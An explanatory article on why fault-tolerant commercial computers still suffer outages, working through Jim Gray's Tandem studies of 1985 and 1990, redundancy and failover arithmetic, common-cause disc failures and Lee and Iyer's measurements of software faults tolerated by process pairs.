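# Causes of outages in fault-tolerant commercial computer systems

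## How redundancy masks faults, and how outages are counted

A fault-tolerant computer system keeps serving its users when one of its parts breaks. Designers achieve this mostly by duplicating parts, such as processors, power supplies and discs, so that the working part can take over from the broken one. Banks, stock exchanges and telephone companies have bought such machines for decades, and the large Internet services apply the same idea to whole buildings of servers.

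Computer systems with duplicated components still go down. Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) was, he believed, the first study of failures in a commercial fault-tolerant system, the NonStop machines made by his employer, Tandem Computers. Hardware caused few of the outages, while software and the people who administered the machines caused most. Most later studies of telephone exchanges, websites and cloud providers have reached similar conclusions. Readers can easily misread the percentages in these studies if they don't know how redundancy works and what an outage study counts.

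### Faults, failures and outages

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or mistake in part of the system, such as a worn bearing, a wrong line of code or a mistyped command. It can lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. Many errors have no effect outside the system. A failure happens when an error affects the service that users see, and the outage lasts from the failure until correct service returns. Masking keeps a fault in one part from causing an outage, usually because another part takes over.

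By this definition, a cash machine that pays out the wrong amounts is in outage even though its screen is on. Avižienis and colleagues call a deliberate halt a shutdown, not an outage. Operators tend to use "outage" more loosely, for a period when users cannot get the service or an essential part of it. Outage tallies differ in whether they include planned maintenance, depending on who compiles them.

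Reliability also differs from availability. Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing within the specified response time. A machine that halted at any sign of a possible error would be very reliable in this sense but available too rarely to be of much use.

Two averages describe how often a system stops and for how long. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is operating time divided by the number of failures. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure to restored service. Availability is the share of time the system is usable:

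```
availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)
```

Gray's example is a well-managed conventional transaction system of the mid-1980s, which failed about once every two weeks and took ninety minutes to come back. Two weeks is 336 hours, and 336 / (336 + 1.5) comes to 99.6%. That leaves some 39 hours of outage a year, and Gray noted that outages usually came when demand was highest. (A few lines later he speaks of an outage every ten days, which would make it 99.4%. These are round numbers.)

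Hardly any of the ninety minutes is spent on repair in the ordinary sense. Staff take a few minutes to realise that there is a problem and that only a restart will help. The operator then takes about five more to save a snapshot of the system for later analysis. The operating system takes a few minutes to start, and the database a few more. Reconnecting a large network of terminals may take an hour. By then a backlog has built up, so the load is heaviest as soon as the system is back in service.

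An availability percentage does not show how many outages occurred or how long each one lasted. Twenty-six 90-minute outages in a year give the same percentage as a single 39-hour outage, but they affect the customer differently. Partial outages also need weighting. If 90% of a database is available to 90% of the terminals, Gray calls the system 81% available.

### Spares and failover

According to the formula, availability improves when failures are less frequent or shorter. Redundancy shortens them. Gray gave the example of a bank's cash machines, about one in a hundred of which is out of order at any time, so a site with one machine is available at most 99% of the time. If each site has two machines and two communications lines, a customer who finds one machine broken can use the other. If the machines break independently, both are out of order about one time in ten thousand. A broken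 machine takes as long to repair as before, but to the customer the repair seems instantaneous.

Gray turned this into a general method. Engineers divide the system into modules that can fail and be replaced independently, and design each to run for more than a year between failures. They make every module fail-fast, meaning it either works correctly or stops at once. The rest of the system detects the stop either because the module signals its own failure or because its regular "I am alive" messages cease. A spare module then takes over the load. Gray wanted this switch, called failover, to take seconds, including detection, so that users see only a short delay. Tandem's process pairs applied the same method to running programs.

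Bartlett, Gray and Horst (1987), in *Fault Tolerance in Tandem Computer Systems*, describe the design as "single-fault-tolerant": its fail-fast modules, with two paths between them, can survive one fault at a time. After a failover there may be no spare until someone replaces the failed module, so Tandem designed its machines to be repaired while running. If the system hides a failed disc so well that no operator learns of it, the disc goes unreplaced and a fault in the second disc causes an outage. Avižienis and colleagues warn of this gradual loss of protection and note that practical designs therefore combine masking with error detection.

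Two copies of a component are enough to mask a fault in one of them if both are fail-fast, meaning that a copy always stops answering when it breaks. Any copy that still answers is then correct. If a broken copy kept answering, the two answers would differ, and comparing them would not show which was right.

### Why two copies can do the work of 20,000

Without that property, masking faults takes a great deal of redundancy. Von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, asked how to build a reliable machine from components that occasionally give a wrong output and keep running. He replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and every component with a matching network. Part of the network performs the component's function, and the rest brings the wires in a bundle back towards agreement when they start to differ. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry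 a pulse and "no" if at most 7% do, and anything in between is a malfunction.

He assumed that each component errs once in 200 operations. If the error rate is above about one in 93, no bundle is large enough to make the risk of malfunction arbitrarily small. A bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in almost 3% of operations. The rate falls to under two in ten billion with 10,000 wires, and to about 3 in 10^19 with 20,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run eight hours between errors needs bundles of 14,000 wires. For a human nervous system meant to go 10,000 years without a serious error, he calculated 28,000. Because the bundle sizes differ only by a factor of two despite the enormous difference in requirements, he settled on 20,000 as the order of magnitude.

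Gray cites this as a redundancy of 20,000 for an MTBF of 100 years. The 20,000 is von Neumann's, but the 100 years matches neither of his two examples. It may come from Shannon's *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), which described a machine of the brain's size and speed running for 100 years with about one error. Shannon put the redundancy at 60,000 to 1, which fits von Neumann's count of three components for every wire in the bundle.

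Gray says Tandem needed only two of everything because its machines were modular. In von Neumann's model, the whole system fails if any bundle fails, whereas in a modular machine the damage stays inside the module. That explanation seems right but incomplete. Von Neumann's components err once in 200 operations, and nobody finds or replaces the bad ones, while Tandem's modules ran for a year or more, stopped when they broke, and were replaced. Gray concedes that the older components were worse, and he counts fail-fast design as part of the method. Better components and fail-fast design both contributed a lot to the reduction in redundancy from 20,000 to two.

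### The mirrored pair

Gray's worked example calculates how long it takes for both discs in a pair holding the same data to be dead at once. Each disc has an MTBF of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. Gray allows a generous 24 hours to replace a dead disc and assumes that the discs fail independently.

With two discs running, one of them fails every 5,000 hours on average. The data are then at risk for 24 hours, and the chance that the survivor fails in that window is 24/10,000, or about one in 417. Both discs are therefore down together once in about 5,000 × 417 hours:

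```
MTBF of the pair = MTBF² / (2 × MTTR)
                 = 10,000² / (2 × 24)
                 ≈ 2.08 million hours ≈ 240 years
```

*A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (Patterson, Gibson and Katz, 1988) derives a general formula for arrays of discs, which reduces to this one for a single pair. An MTBF of 240 years means that an owner of 240 such pairs who keeps replacing the dead discs should expect to lose about one pair a year, not that any disc will last 240 years.

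Gray puts the figure at "over 1000 years" but does not show how he calculated it. Dropping the 2 from the formula yields only about 475 years, and with the 2 kept, repair would have to take less than six hours to reach 1,000. His field data support his figure somewhat better. Tandem's sample held over 20,000 discs that had run for over 100 million hours in total, and he saw 19 double failures, or seven after he excluded products with early problems. He took this to mean an MTBF above 5 million hours for a pair, which he thought close enough to 1,000 years, though 5 million hours is about 570 years. He also seems to have divided the hours of single discs by the failures of pairs. If nearly all the discs ran in pairs, there were some 50 million pair-hours, and the MTBF was about 300 years counting all 19 failures, or 800 counting only the seven. The formula would have predicted 24 double failures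 over those pair-hours, compared with the 19 he saw.

Gray's arithmetic looks wrong by a factor of four or more, but his point still holds. Mirroring turned a part that fails about once a year into a pair that fails once in centuries.

The independence assumption matters far more than the factor of four. Pairing the discs raises MTBF only because the second disc has one chance in 417 of failing before the first is repaired, and the calculation holds only if the first failure doesn't make the second more likely. If one disc failure in 417 also caused the partner to fail, the pair's MTBF would halve. Patterson and colleagues state the assumption and name an earthquake and a power surge as exceptions. Gray admits that failures "are not quite independent" in practice, and relies on repairs faster than 24 hours to compensate.

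### When the copies fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several replicas (copies kept so that another can take over) from one cause. The cause can be external, such as a fire or power surge, or it can be a fault within the replicas themselves. In March 2020 the server maker HPE warned customers that a firmware fault would make certain solid-state drives fail at 40,000 hours of operation, about four and a half years. Neither the drives nor their data would be recoverable, and drives that had entered service together would "likely fail nearly simultaneously", according to the HPE bulletin quoted in *Certain HPE SSD Drives Will Brick After 40K Hours* (Virtualization Review, 2020). An earlier fault of the same kind made drives fail at 32,768 hours (*HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs*, StorageReview). HPE released corrected firmware for both.

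Mirroring two such drives bought on the same day gives almost no protection against this fault. The second drive will almost certainly fail before the repair is finished, and adding a third drive from the same delivery would not help.

Something like this probably happened to Hacker News, a discussion site, in July 2022. Its main server failed, the operators switched to the fallback server, and within hours that failed too, so they had to restore the site from backups. The Stack reported that users traced the failures to the 40,000-hour fault. According to LowEndBox's *An Incredibly Amazing Co-Incidence Of Doubled, Double Disk Failures!*, each server had its own mirrored pair of drives. If so, four drives failed, although by the formula even one double failure should have taken centuries. The 40,000-hour fault is the users' inference, but it is much more plausible than four independent failures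 happening by coincidence.

Pâris and Long studied the general case, in which a defect affects most of a production batch. Such failures are much rarer than random ones, but they can destroy data that mirroring was supposed to protect. They proposed keeping the copies on discs from different batches, and possibly from different manufacturers. Even von Neumann's 20,000 wires depended on errors being independent. He had to shuffle the wires in each bundle to keep the errors random, and warned that without shuffling, errors might build up instead of cancelling out.

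### Which faults an outage study sees

An outage study covers only the faults that redundancy failed to mask. Gray calculated from known device failure rates that the machines in his sample had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, and that fewer than one in a thousand had led to a double failure or interrupted service. He was also sure that operators had made many more mistakes than the few dozen he could count, and that most of their mistakes had not brought a system down.

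So the share of outages due to hardware is a poor measure of how often hardware breaks. Because shares add up to 100%, masking hardware faults also raises software's share. If a machine has ten hardware outages and ten software outages a year, and duplication then masks nine of the hardware faults, software's share rises from 50% to 91% even though software fails no more often. Shares also don't show how much masking has reduced outages overall. Gray reports that Tandem's MTBF for hardware, software and operations was more than 500 times that of conventional computers, while the proportions among the causes stayed about the same, so the percentages alone would not show the improvement.

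Redundancy also makes it harder to assign an outage a single cause. In a machine that survives any single fault, an outage often involves two. For example, a processor board fails, the spare takes over, and then a technician who has come to replace the failed board unplugs the working one. An analyst who can record only one cause could choose either hardware or maintenance. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which leaves room for that judgement. Gray attributed an outage to maintenance whenever the system failed while someone was servicing or extending it, and he admitted that the evidence was usually circumstantial.

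## Tandem's customers, 1985 and 1990

Tandem's NonStop computers had two of nearly everything. Several processors shared the work and were connected by two separate buses, so losing one bus did not cut off any processor. Each controller for discs, tapes or communications lines had two ports on two independent channels. Customers could mirror their discs, though not all did. A program ran as a process pair, with the primary on one processor and the backup on another. In a power cut, the machine kept its data and the state of its communications for over four hours, and resumed work when the power returned. Staff could add equipment and install software without stopping service.

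Gray's 1985 study covers seven months of failures that customers reported to Tandem. The sample included more than 2,000 systems, which together ran for over 1,300 years. Customers reported 166 failures, including a fire and a flood. On average, each system failed once every 7.8 years, while conventional designs at the time typically failed about once a week.

He based his breakdown of causes on 107 of the 166 failures. About a third of the failures were "infant mortality", in which a new hardware or software product kept failing because of the same early defect, producing clusters of reports. He excluded the systems with these failures, along with a handful of failures of unmirrored discs, which had no spare to take over. MTBF for the remaining systems rose to "over 11 years".

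### What stopped the machines

The table below gives his breakdown, with what he wrote about how fully customers reported each kind of outage.

| Cause | Share of outages | MTBF in years | Reporting by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 | |
| – maintenance | 25% | 52 | |
| – operations | 9% | | probably under-reported |
| – configuration | 8% | | |
| Software | 25% | 50 | |
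| – Tandem's own | 21% | | almost all reported |
| – customers' applications | 4% | | about 30% reported |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 | about 75% reported |
| – discs | 7% | | |
| – communications controllers | 6% | | |
| – tapes | 2% | | |
| – power supplies | 2% | | |
| – central hardware | 1% | | |
| Environment | 14% | 87 | |
| – power | 9% | | short power cuts rarely reported |
| – communications lines | 3% | | |
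| – facilities | 2% | | |
| Unknown | 3% | | |
| All causes | 103% | 11 | about 50% reported |

Administration here means the work people do to keep the system running. Maintenance is servicing the machine and adding hardware or software to it. Operations is the operators' day-to-day work. Configuration is assembling the right collection of software, hardware and microcode (the low-level code inside the hardware).

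The main categories add up to 102%, but Gray printed a total of 103%. He may have put percent signs after counts of outages. Total loss of the lines to the local exchange happened three times and is listed as 3%, and seven mirrored pairs of discs failed, with discs listed as 7%. The fire and the flood would account for the 2% for facilities. One maintenance outage every 52 years, over 1,300 years, comes to 25 outages, which matches the 25% listed for maintenance. With 107 outages in the sample, it makes little difference whether the figures are counts or percentages.

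The numbers are small enough for chance to affect the ranking. If hardware caused 18 outages in these seven months, it could easily have caused 14 or 22 in the next seven by chance alone, and software could as easily have caused 20 as 30. Administration probably was the largest cause, but these numbers alone don't establish that software caused more outages than hardware. The data were also rough. In his acknowledgements, Gray admits to several "outrageous assumptions" and to having had to reconcile contradictory stories about the same events.

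Although administrators accounted for 42% of the outages, Gray was amazed that they did so well. They made 41 critical mistakes in over 1,300 years of operation, or one every 31 years per system. He credited their great care and a design that tolerated some of their mistakes.

### Outages that customers did not report

Gray based his overall reporting rate of 50% on interviews with a sample of customers. Four large customers who kept careful records of their outages had an MTBF of about four years, roughly half the 7.8 years in the reports to Tandem. This is decent support for his estimate, but four customers are not many, and large installations may fail more often than small ones, in which case underreporting would not explain the whole gap.

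Customers had good reason to tell Tandem about faults in Tandem's software, but much less reason to report faults in their own. Gray remarks that an operator who has brought the system down is less likely to mention it. Power cuts hardly seemed worth a call, since the machine resumed by itself. Urban power in North America typically failed every two months, so over 1,300 system-years the machines would have met nearly 8,000 power cuts, less those at sites with emergency power. The table includes about nine. Whether the rest count as outages depends on whether they are judged by someone at the computer's site or by a customer elsewhere who wants to use it.

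He corrected the table for only one of these gaps. If customers reported 30% of the outages caused by their own applications, the share of outages caused by applications rises from 4% to 12%, and the share caused by all software rises from 25% to 30%.

Together, his other guesses change the breakdown of causes much more. If customers reported half of their outages, the total was about 214 rather than 107. The 18 hardware outages become 24 at a reporting rate of 75%. Outages caused by Tandem's software stay at about 21, and those caused by applications rise from 4 to 13. These three causes account for 58 outages, which leaves about 156, or nearly three quarters of the total, for administration, the environment and unknown causes. If customers also reported nearly all the maintenance outages in that group, they reported only about one in four of the others.

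The three-quarters figure is a product of guesses and is too uncertain to quote as a finding. The estimates do show the direction of the table's errors. The true shares of hardware and of Tandem's own software were almost certainly lower than in the table, and the share of people and surroundings was higher. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, by Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, later found that operator error was the largest single cause of failure in two of three Internet services.

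### What perfect hardware would have added

The 50,000 hardware faults that Gray calculated for his sample come to about 38 per system per year, or one every nine or ten days. Without redundancy, a system would have stopped that often if every fault were serious enough to stop it, though some, such as a tape drive fault, might not be. Redundancy reduced hardware outages to one per system every 73 years. Even after a correction for unreported outages, only about one fault in 2,000 stopped a system. The 50,000 is an estimate and could be far off, but if the true number were only 20,000, redundancy would still have masked all but about one fault in 800.

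There was little left to gain from better hardware after that. The outage rates of separate causes add up, so the rate without hardware outages is a subtraction:

```
all causes          1/11          = 0.091 outages a year
hardware            1/73          = 0.014 outages a year
all but hardware    0.091 − 0.014 = 0.077 outages a year
                                  = one outage every 13 years
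```

Eliminating all hardware outages would have raised the system's mean time between failures (MTBF) from about 11 years to about 13. Without software outages, the MTBF would have been 14 years, and without administrative outages, 17. Without either software or administrative outages, it would have been 26 years.

The rates in Gray's table add up to one outage every 12 or 13 years, not the 11 he gives. With those rates, perfect hardware would raise the mean time between failures (MTBF) to about 15 years. Under-reporting makes the gain smaller. If the true MTBF was 5.5 years and hardware actually caused one outage per system every 55 years, perfect hardware would have added about seven months.

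Perfect hardware would also have prevented some maintenance outages, making the gain larger, because technicians working on a machine with a broken part sometimes unplugged the wrong module. The size of this effect is unknown because the maintenance figure combines hardware and software work. If perfect hardware had prevented every maintenance outage, the system MTBF would have been 17 years. The MTBF with perfect hardware therefore lies between 13 and 17 years, probably nearer 13, because software needed far more fixes than hardware did.

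Gray argues that one copy of a file might last a year and two copies millennia, but that a third barely makes the system more reliable, because by then other failures cause its outages. He says the same about running a program in triplicate.

### Fix it, or leave it alone

People changing the system caused a large part of the outages in the table, and the table leaves out the new products. With the new products put back, the total is 166 outages, of which 50 or so came from products in their infancy, about 25 from maintenance and 8 from configuration. So roughly half of everything customers reported had to do with something new or something that somebody was altering. (The new products count for too much in this sum, since one defect could produce many reports.)

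Gray concluded from this that customers should install proven hardware and software and then leave them alone. But a Tandem study had found that a "high percentage" of outages came from hardware and software bugs that Tandem had already fixed, because customers had not installed the fixes. This was a reason to install every fix as soon as it arrived. Gray summed up the contradiction as "never change it and change it ASAP!"

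Most installations put off changes until the next major release and relied on the machine's fault tolerance in the meantime, reasoning that a system that worked yesterday would probably work tomorrow.

Gray thought that Tandem's customers were right to put off software fixes but wrong to put off hardware maintenance and fixes. Skipping preventive hardware maintenance avoids errors such as unplugging the wrong component in the short term, but is disastrous in the long term. Hardware fixes are also few enough to install promptly, while software fixes outnumber them by several orders of magnitude. Gray therefore recommended installing a software fix only if the bug was causing outages. Otherwise, customers should wait for a major release and test it carefully in their own environment before installing it. He cited similar conclusions by E. Adams, published in an IBM journal in 1984. Adams had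 pointed out that most bugs are very unlikely to be encountered a second time.

Gray's figures suggest that any given bug was very unlikely to cause an outage. Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and he conservatively guessed that one bug per thousand lines survives testing, which makes about 4,000 bugs in every machine. Tandem's software caused an outage only about once in 60 years per machine. If all the bugs were equally likely to cause an outage, each would cause one in 240,000 years on a single machine, or one in more than a century across all 2,000 machines. An operator would therefore have little reason to take even a small risk to remove such a bug.

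But a few bugs cause outages often while most never cause any, and Tandem hears about and fixes the frequent ones. The study's finding about known bugs and Adams's finding about rediscovery can therefore both be true. A small number of fixes would prevent most of the trouble, and the operator has to work out which ones.

To choose between installing a fix and waiting, an operator would need to know how often a change goes wrong. Gray reports one maintenance outage every 52 years but not how often staff did maintenance. Suppose they worked on each system once a month. Then about one session in 600 ended in an outage, and a fix that needs its own session is worth installing only if the bug has more than a one in 600 chance of striking that system before the next release. With yearly releases, a bug at that threshold would strike three or four times a year across 2,000 systems. That is close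 to the study's rule of installing a fix when the bug is causing outages. If staff worked on each system once a year, the risk per session would be one in 52, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

Waiting for the major release carries a risk not included in this calculation, because the release is itself a new product with undiscovered bugs. An operator who waits makes fewer but larger changes, which is presumably the reason for the strong emphasis on testing in the study.

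Gray's longer-term answer was to give people less to do, with machines that configured themselves and needed hardly any maintenance. Where the system still needed input from an operator, he wanted the procedure to be simple and to tolerate wrong input. Tandem's newest discs already required no scheduled maintenance and no special training to install.

### A copy at another site

Gray thought a third copy of the data added nothing unless it was kept at a remote location, which he recommended for customers who could afford it. The remote site would have different administrators, hardware and surroundings, but the same software. From his table, he concluded that a remote replica protects against the 75% of failures not caused by software. He expected it to help against most software faults too, because many of them do not recur when another machine tries the same operation.

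If the claim holds in full, only the software outages remain and the system's MTBF rises from 11 years to 50, the largest improvement projected for any measure in his paper.

Gray got the 75% by subtracting from 100, though, and had no sample of customers with remote replicas to check it against. The reasoning is sound for fires, floods and power cuts, because they happen in one place. Administration is the largest part of the 75%, and whether the reasoning holds there depends on how the customer runs the two sites. Two separate teams are unlikely to type the same wrong command within the same hour, but a single team in charge of both sites can easily do so, and even separate teams can follow the same wrong instructions. Replication can also copy a mistake. If an operator deletes the wrong records and the replica receives every update immediately, the records are soon gone from both sites.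 Gray mentions replicas that receive updates only periodically, which would leave some time to notice the mistake.

The 50-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption about administrators. If half of the administrative outages took down both sites, the MTBF would be only about 28 years. That would still be a large improvement on 11 years, so remote replication still looks like good advice. The 75% is best read as the most that replication could achieve against these causes, when the two sites are run independently.

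### The census of 1990

Five years later, *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) again analysed the outages that customers had reported to Tandem. Gray described a "dramatic" shift since 1985. Software now accounted for 62% of the outages and system operations for 15%, while hardware and its maintenance had improved so much that he no longer regarded either as a major source of outages.

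Gray had partly predicted these results in 1985. He expected hardware to keep improving through better design, more functions on each chip and fewer connectors, but he was more pessimistic about software and administration because systems were getting more complex. Maintenance turned out better than he feared. The easier procedures he had called for may have helped, and more reliable hardware must have helped too, because it needed fewer repairs.

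Software's share of outages rose from 25% to 62%. Whether the quality of Tandem's programs fell sharply depends on how often software caused outages, which can be calculated from its share and the overall outage rate. *Computer System Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides (Sanders, 2006), cites the census for a mean time to failure of 21 years, or about 48 outages per 1,000 system-years. The table below compares this with the rates for 1985.

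| Reported outages per 1,000 system-years | 1985, the 107 analysed | 1985, all 166 | 1990 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 82 | 128 | 48 |
| Software | 20 | 32 to 55 | 30 |
| Everything else | 62 | 73 to 96 | 18 |

The middle column gives a range because Gray's 1985 paper has no breakdown of all 166 failures. If software caused 25% of them, as it did of the 107, its rate was 32. Another published split of Tandem's 1985 outages attributes 43% to software and 30% to hardware, presumably because it includes the new products. That would make software's rate 55.

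Outages from causes other than software fell to between a fifth and a third of their 1985 rate, whichever 1985 count is used. Hardware outages fell from 14 per 1,000 system-years by the narrow count, or 38 by the broad one, to about 5 in 1989, when hardware caused about a tenth of all outages.

The change in software's outage rate depends on which earlier count is the baseline. The rate rose by half, from 20 to 30, when measured against the 107 outages, but stayed about level or fell by nearly half when measured against all 166. The broad count is probably the fairer baseline, because the census covers outages that customers reported and its summary gives no indication that new products were excluded. Software therefore most likely held steady or improved.

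Even on the narrow count, most of the rise in software's share of outages came from a fall in outages from other causes. Had software stayed at 20 outages per 1,000 system-years while everything else fell to 18, its share would still have risen from 25% to 53%. Gray says much the same in the census: as the other components become more reliable, software "necessarily" becomes the dominant cause.

Tandem also had much more software by 1990. In 1985 its code was growing by about 20% a year, and at that pace 4 million lines would grow to 10 million in five years. A 50% rise in the outage rate, with two and a half times as much code, would mean that each line was causing fewer outages than before, although customers still faced a higher rate overall.

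Operations caused about 7 outages per 1,000 system-years in both 1985 and the later census, although its share of all outages rose from 9% to 15%. If Gray defined the category the same way both times, operators brought systems down about as often as before. If the later category also included configuration, the combined rate for operations and configuration fell by nearly half.

### How far to trust the 62%

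Gray acknowledged that customers were still under-reporting outages caused by operations and the environment. His main conclusion, that hardware and its maintenance were no longer major sources of outages, still holds because customers did report most hardware outages, and adding the missing operator errors and power cuts would lower hardware's share further.

Software's lead over operators is much less secure. Customers reported about four times as many outages from software as from operations, so the two causes would have been equal if customers reported every software outage but only one in four of those caused by operators' mistakes. Gray's guesses for 1985 imply a reporting rate of about one in four for the causes that customers preferred not to disclose. Customers presumably also failed to report faults in their own applications, which would restore some of software's lead. The census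 supports the claim that software was the largest cause of the outages reported to Tandem, but it is uncertain whether software was the largest cause of all outages customers had.

The same caution applies to the 21-year figure. Sanders compares it with surveys of ordinary systems at 1,383 organisations in Japan and 450 companies in the United States, where the mean time to failure was 6 to 12 weeks and an outage lasted one to four hours. On those figures, Tandem's machines ran about 90 to 180 times longer between failures, or 45 to 90 times if Tandem still heard of only half its customers' outages. Dividing 11 years by one week gives roughly Gray's 1985 factor of more than 500, but that calculation leaves out the new products, does not correct for under-reporting and uses the shorter of his two figures for conventional machines (one week, not two). Gray also mentions a factor of about 100,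 which fits the evidence from both years better.

The shift towards outages caused by software also weakens Gray's 1985 case for a remote replica. He had reasoned that a second site protects against every other outage, but by 1990 those were only 38% of the reported ones. Most of a replica's value now depended on whether a second copy of the same software would survive the fault that had stopped the first. Gray had some reason for optimism, since in a sample of 132 software faults he had found only one that also stopped the backup.

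## Why a backup running the same software often survives a bug

In Tandem's process pairs, the backup usually kept running after a software bug stopped the primary, although Tandem had designed the pairs to survive broken hardware. This is surprising because both processors run the same programs, so a bug that stops the primary would be expected to stop the backup as soon as it takes over. Mirrored discs usually avoid failing together because they wear out at different times, but software does not wear out.

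### What happens in a takeover

Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, describe how backups took over when a processor failed. Each Tandem machine had two to sixteen processors, and each processor ran its own copy of the GUARDIAN operating system. The primary in a process pair did all the work and regularly sent the backup messages, called checkpoints, that recorded its progress. When GUARDIAN detected an error that its designers considered unrecoverable, it halted the whole processor. The processor then stopped sending "I'm alive" messages, and the backups of all the primaries that had been running there took over. Recovery usually took about ten seconds.

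Gray contrasts this with lockstep, a design in which two processors execute the same instructions at the same time. Lockstep works well against hardware faults because if one processor breaks, the other continues. It does nothing against bugs, because both processors reach the faulty instruction with the same data and fail in the same way. A checkpointed backup starts from a slightly earlier point, some seconds later, on a processor whose memory holds other work, so it repeats the task in slightly different circumstances.

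A checkpoint can also copy corrupted data from the primary to the backup, which may then fail for the same reason. This became less likely when Tandem switched from copying the primary's state to sending a description of each update.

Gray wanted to go further and use pairs in which the backup starts with no record of the work in progress. Such pairs alone would leave databases with half-finished updates, so he combined them with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect either completely or not at all. After a takeover, the system undoes every unfinished transaction and runs it again from the original request. Application programmers could then write ordinary Cobol or Pascal, but those who wrote the core of the operating system still had to program their checkpoints by hand.

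### Bugs that vanish on a second try

Gray argued that the backups succeeded because most bugs left in mature software are "soft", meaning that the operation usually works if the program restarts from a clean state and tries again. He called a soft bug a Heisenbug, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because trying to observe it may disturb the program enough to make it disappear. A bug that recurs every time is called a Bohrbug, because it is solid like Bohr's model of the atom.

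A bug that shows up on every attempt is easy to find, so most of these are gone after design reviews, trials and months of production. The bugs that remain appear only under rare conditions that usually pass within seconds, such as a full memory, a brief device malfunction, or a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

Gray presented this as a conjecture and tried to measure it by examining error logs from several dozen systems for the spooler, the program that manages print queues. Tandem had built the spooler from fail-fast processes, and when one stopped on a fault, its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among the 132 faults.

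The count is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 4%, which would still be low. The larger uncertainty is whether other programs behave like the spooler. The log also lists events, not distinct bugs, so a single Heisenbug that stopped the spooler fifty times would add fifty to the total.

Gray's other evidence, a study of IBM's mainframe operating system MVS by Mourad and Andrews, was much less favourable. MVS has recovery routines that try to keep the system running after an error. About 90% of the faults in system software had such a routine, and the routines succeeded 76% of the time. Gray concluded that they multiplied the MTBF of the system software by four, which holds for the faults that had a routine. If the other 10% always stopped the system, the routines saved it in 68% of all cases and multiplied the MTBF by about three.

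### Two hundred halted processors

Lee and Iyer had better data, from 200 problem reports covering about four months of 1991. Each report described a processor halt that seemed to come from a fault in GUARDIAN. Tandem's analysts had examined memory dumps from the halted processors, and Lee and Iyer counted a report as a confirmed software problem only if the analysts had found and fixed the fault. They counted 153 such reports, which traced back to 100 different faults. In another 26, the analysts suspected software but had not found the fault. The remaining 21 came mostly from hardware or from operators' mistakes, such as a wrong entry in a system table.

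The 179 confirmed and suspected reports described 174 failures, because some incidents had produced two reports. In 138 of these failures only one processor halted, so the system survived. In 31, several processors halted. Lee and Iyer left out the other five, one that happened during a restart and four that they could not classify.

The system therefore tolerated 82% of the software failures, but some of the 138 successes provide little evidence about process pairs. In 28, the backup never had to repeat the task that caused the failure. In another 22, the processor that halted was running the backup, so the primary was unaffected. The table shows the result of excluding these cases.

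| Failures counted | One processor halted | Total | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classified failures | 138 | 169 | 82% |
| Without the 28 tasks that the backup did not repeat | 110 | 141 | 78% |
| Also without the 22 halts of a backup's processor | 88 | 119 | 74% |

Lee and Iyer settle on "about 75%".

The 22 halts on the backup's side would not have happened in a system without backups. Process pairs need extra code for checkpoints and takeovers, and that code has its own bugs.

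The system may have tolerated well over 82% of software failures. Experienced Tandem engineers believed that customers did not report about 80% of software failures, and that most of the unreported ones halted a single processor. If the 169 reported failures were only a fifth of the total, there were about 845, and with the same 31 multiple halts, the system tolerated 96% of them. This is plausible, since a customer whose system keeps running has little reason to call. But the estimate rests on the engineers' impression, and the higher percentage would still leave the same 31 multiple halts.

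The most direct test of Gray's hypothesis is what happened when a backup retried the same task. Lee and Iyer identified 40 failures in which the backup repeated the task and the fault did not reappear, and 17 in which the same fault also stopped the backup. The retry therefore worked in 70% of these 57 cases. If the 26 failures with no identified cause were also successful retries, the figure rises to 80%. Most retries worked, as Gray had predicted, but the share was far below 131 out of 132. Under-reporting would account for part of the gap.

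### Why the backups survived

Races and timing problems, the textbook examples of Heisenbugs, made up only 14 of the 100 faults. Many of the others were plain mistakes, such as a wrong constant, an uninitialised variable, or a legitimate situation the designers had not foreseen. A programmer could have found them by reading the code. They were hard to trigger because each needed the processor to be in a particular state, and the backup's processor was usually in a different one.

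In one example, a process that handled input and output asked for a buffer, a piece of memory to hold data in transit. The processor was busy and no buffer was free. The routine that managed the buffers should have returned a failure code, but because of a bug it returned "successful". The process then used an address that had never been set, and GUARDIAN halted the processor. The backup probably made the same request through the same faulty routine, but its own processor had a buffer to spare. (Lee and Iyer call this their best guess, since Tandem normally had memory dumps only from processors that had halted.)

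In another case, an extra line of code made a process transfer one byte too many. Buffers were usually larger than the messages in them, so the extra byte was normally harmless, but when a message exactly filled its buffer, the extra byte overwrote a marker at the end. By the time a check found the damaged marker and halted the processor, the transfer was complete and the backup had its checkpoint, so the backup did not have to repeat the transfer. The checkpoint did not include the damaged marker, so the damage did not reach the backup.

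In one of the 28 cases in which the backup did not repeat the task, an operator ran a monitoring tool with a rarely used option. The tool set up its data with a wrong constant and overwrote part of a memory table. Two system processes later used the corrupted table, and the processor halted. Their backups took over without trouble because the tool had been running only on the halted processor. If the operator had immediately run the same command on the backups' processor, it might well have halted too.

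All three examples depend on the processors sharing little. Each had its own memory and copy of GUARDIAN, and they coordinated only by exchanging messages. Lee and Iyer credit this loose coupling for much of the tolerance they measured. A backup with an exact copy of the primary's memory would have had the same full buffers.

### When the backup stopped too

In 24 of the 31 multiple halts, the second processor to stop was the one running the backup of the failed primary. Lee and Iyer could explain 21 of these 24. The same fault stopped both processors in 17 cases, and in the other four the backup hit a different bug during the takeover. Only one of the 31 multiple halts was a coincidence of two independent faults.

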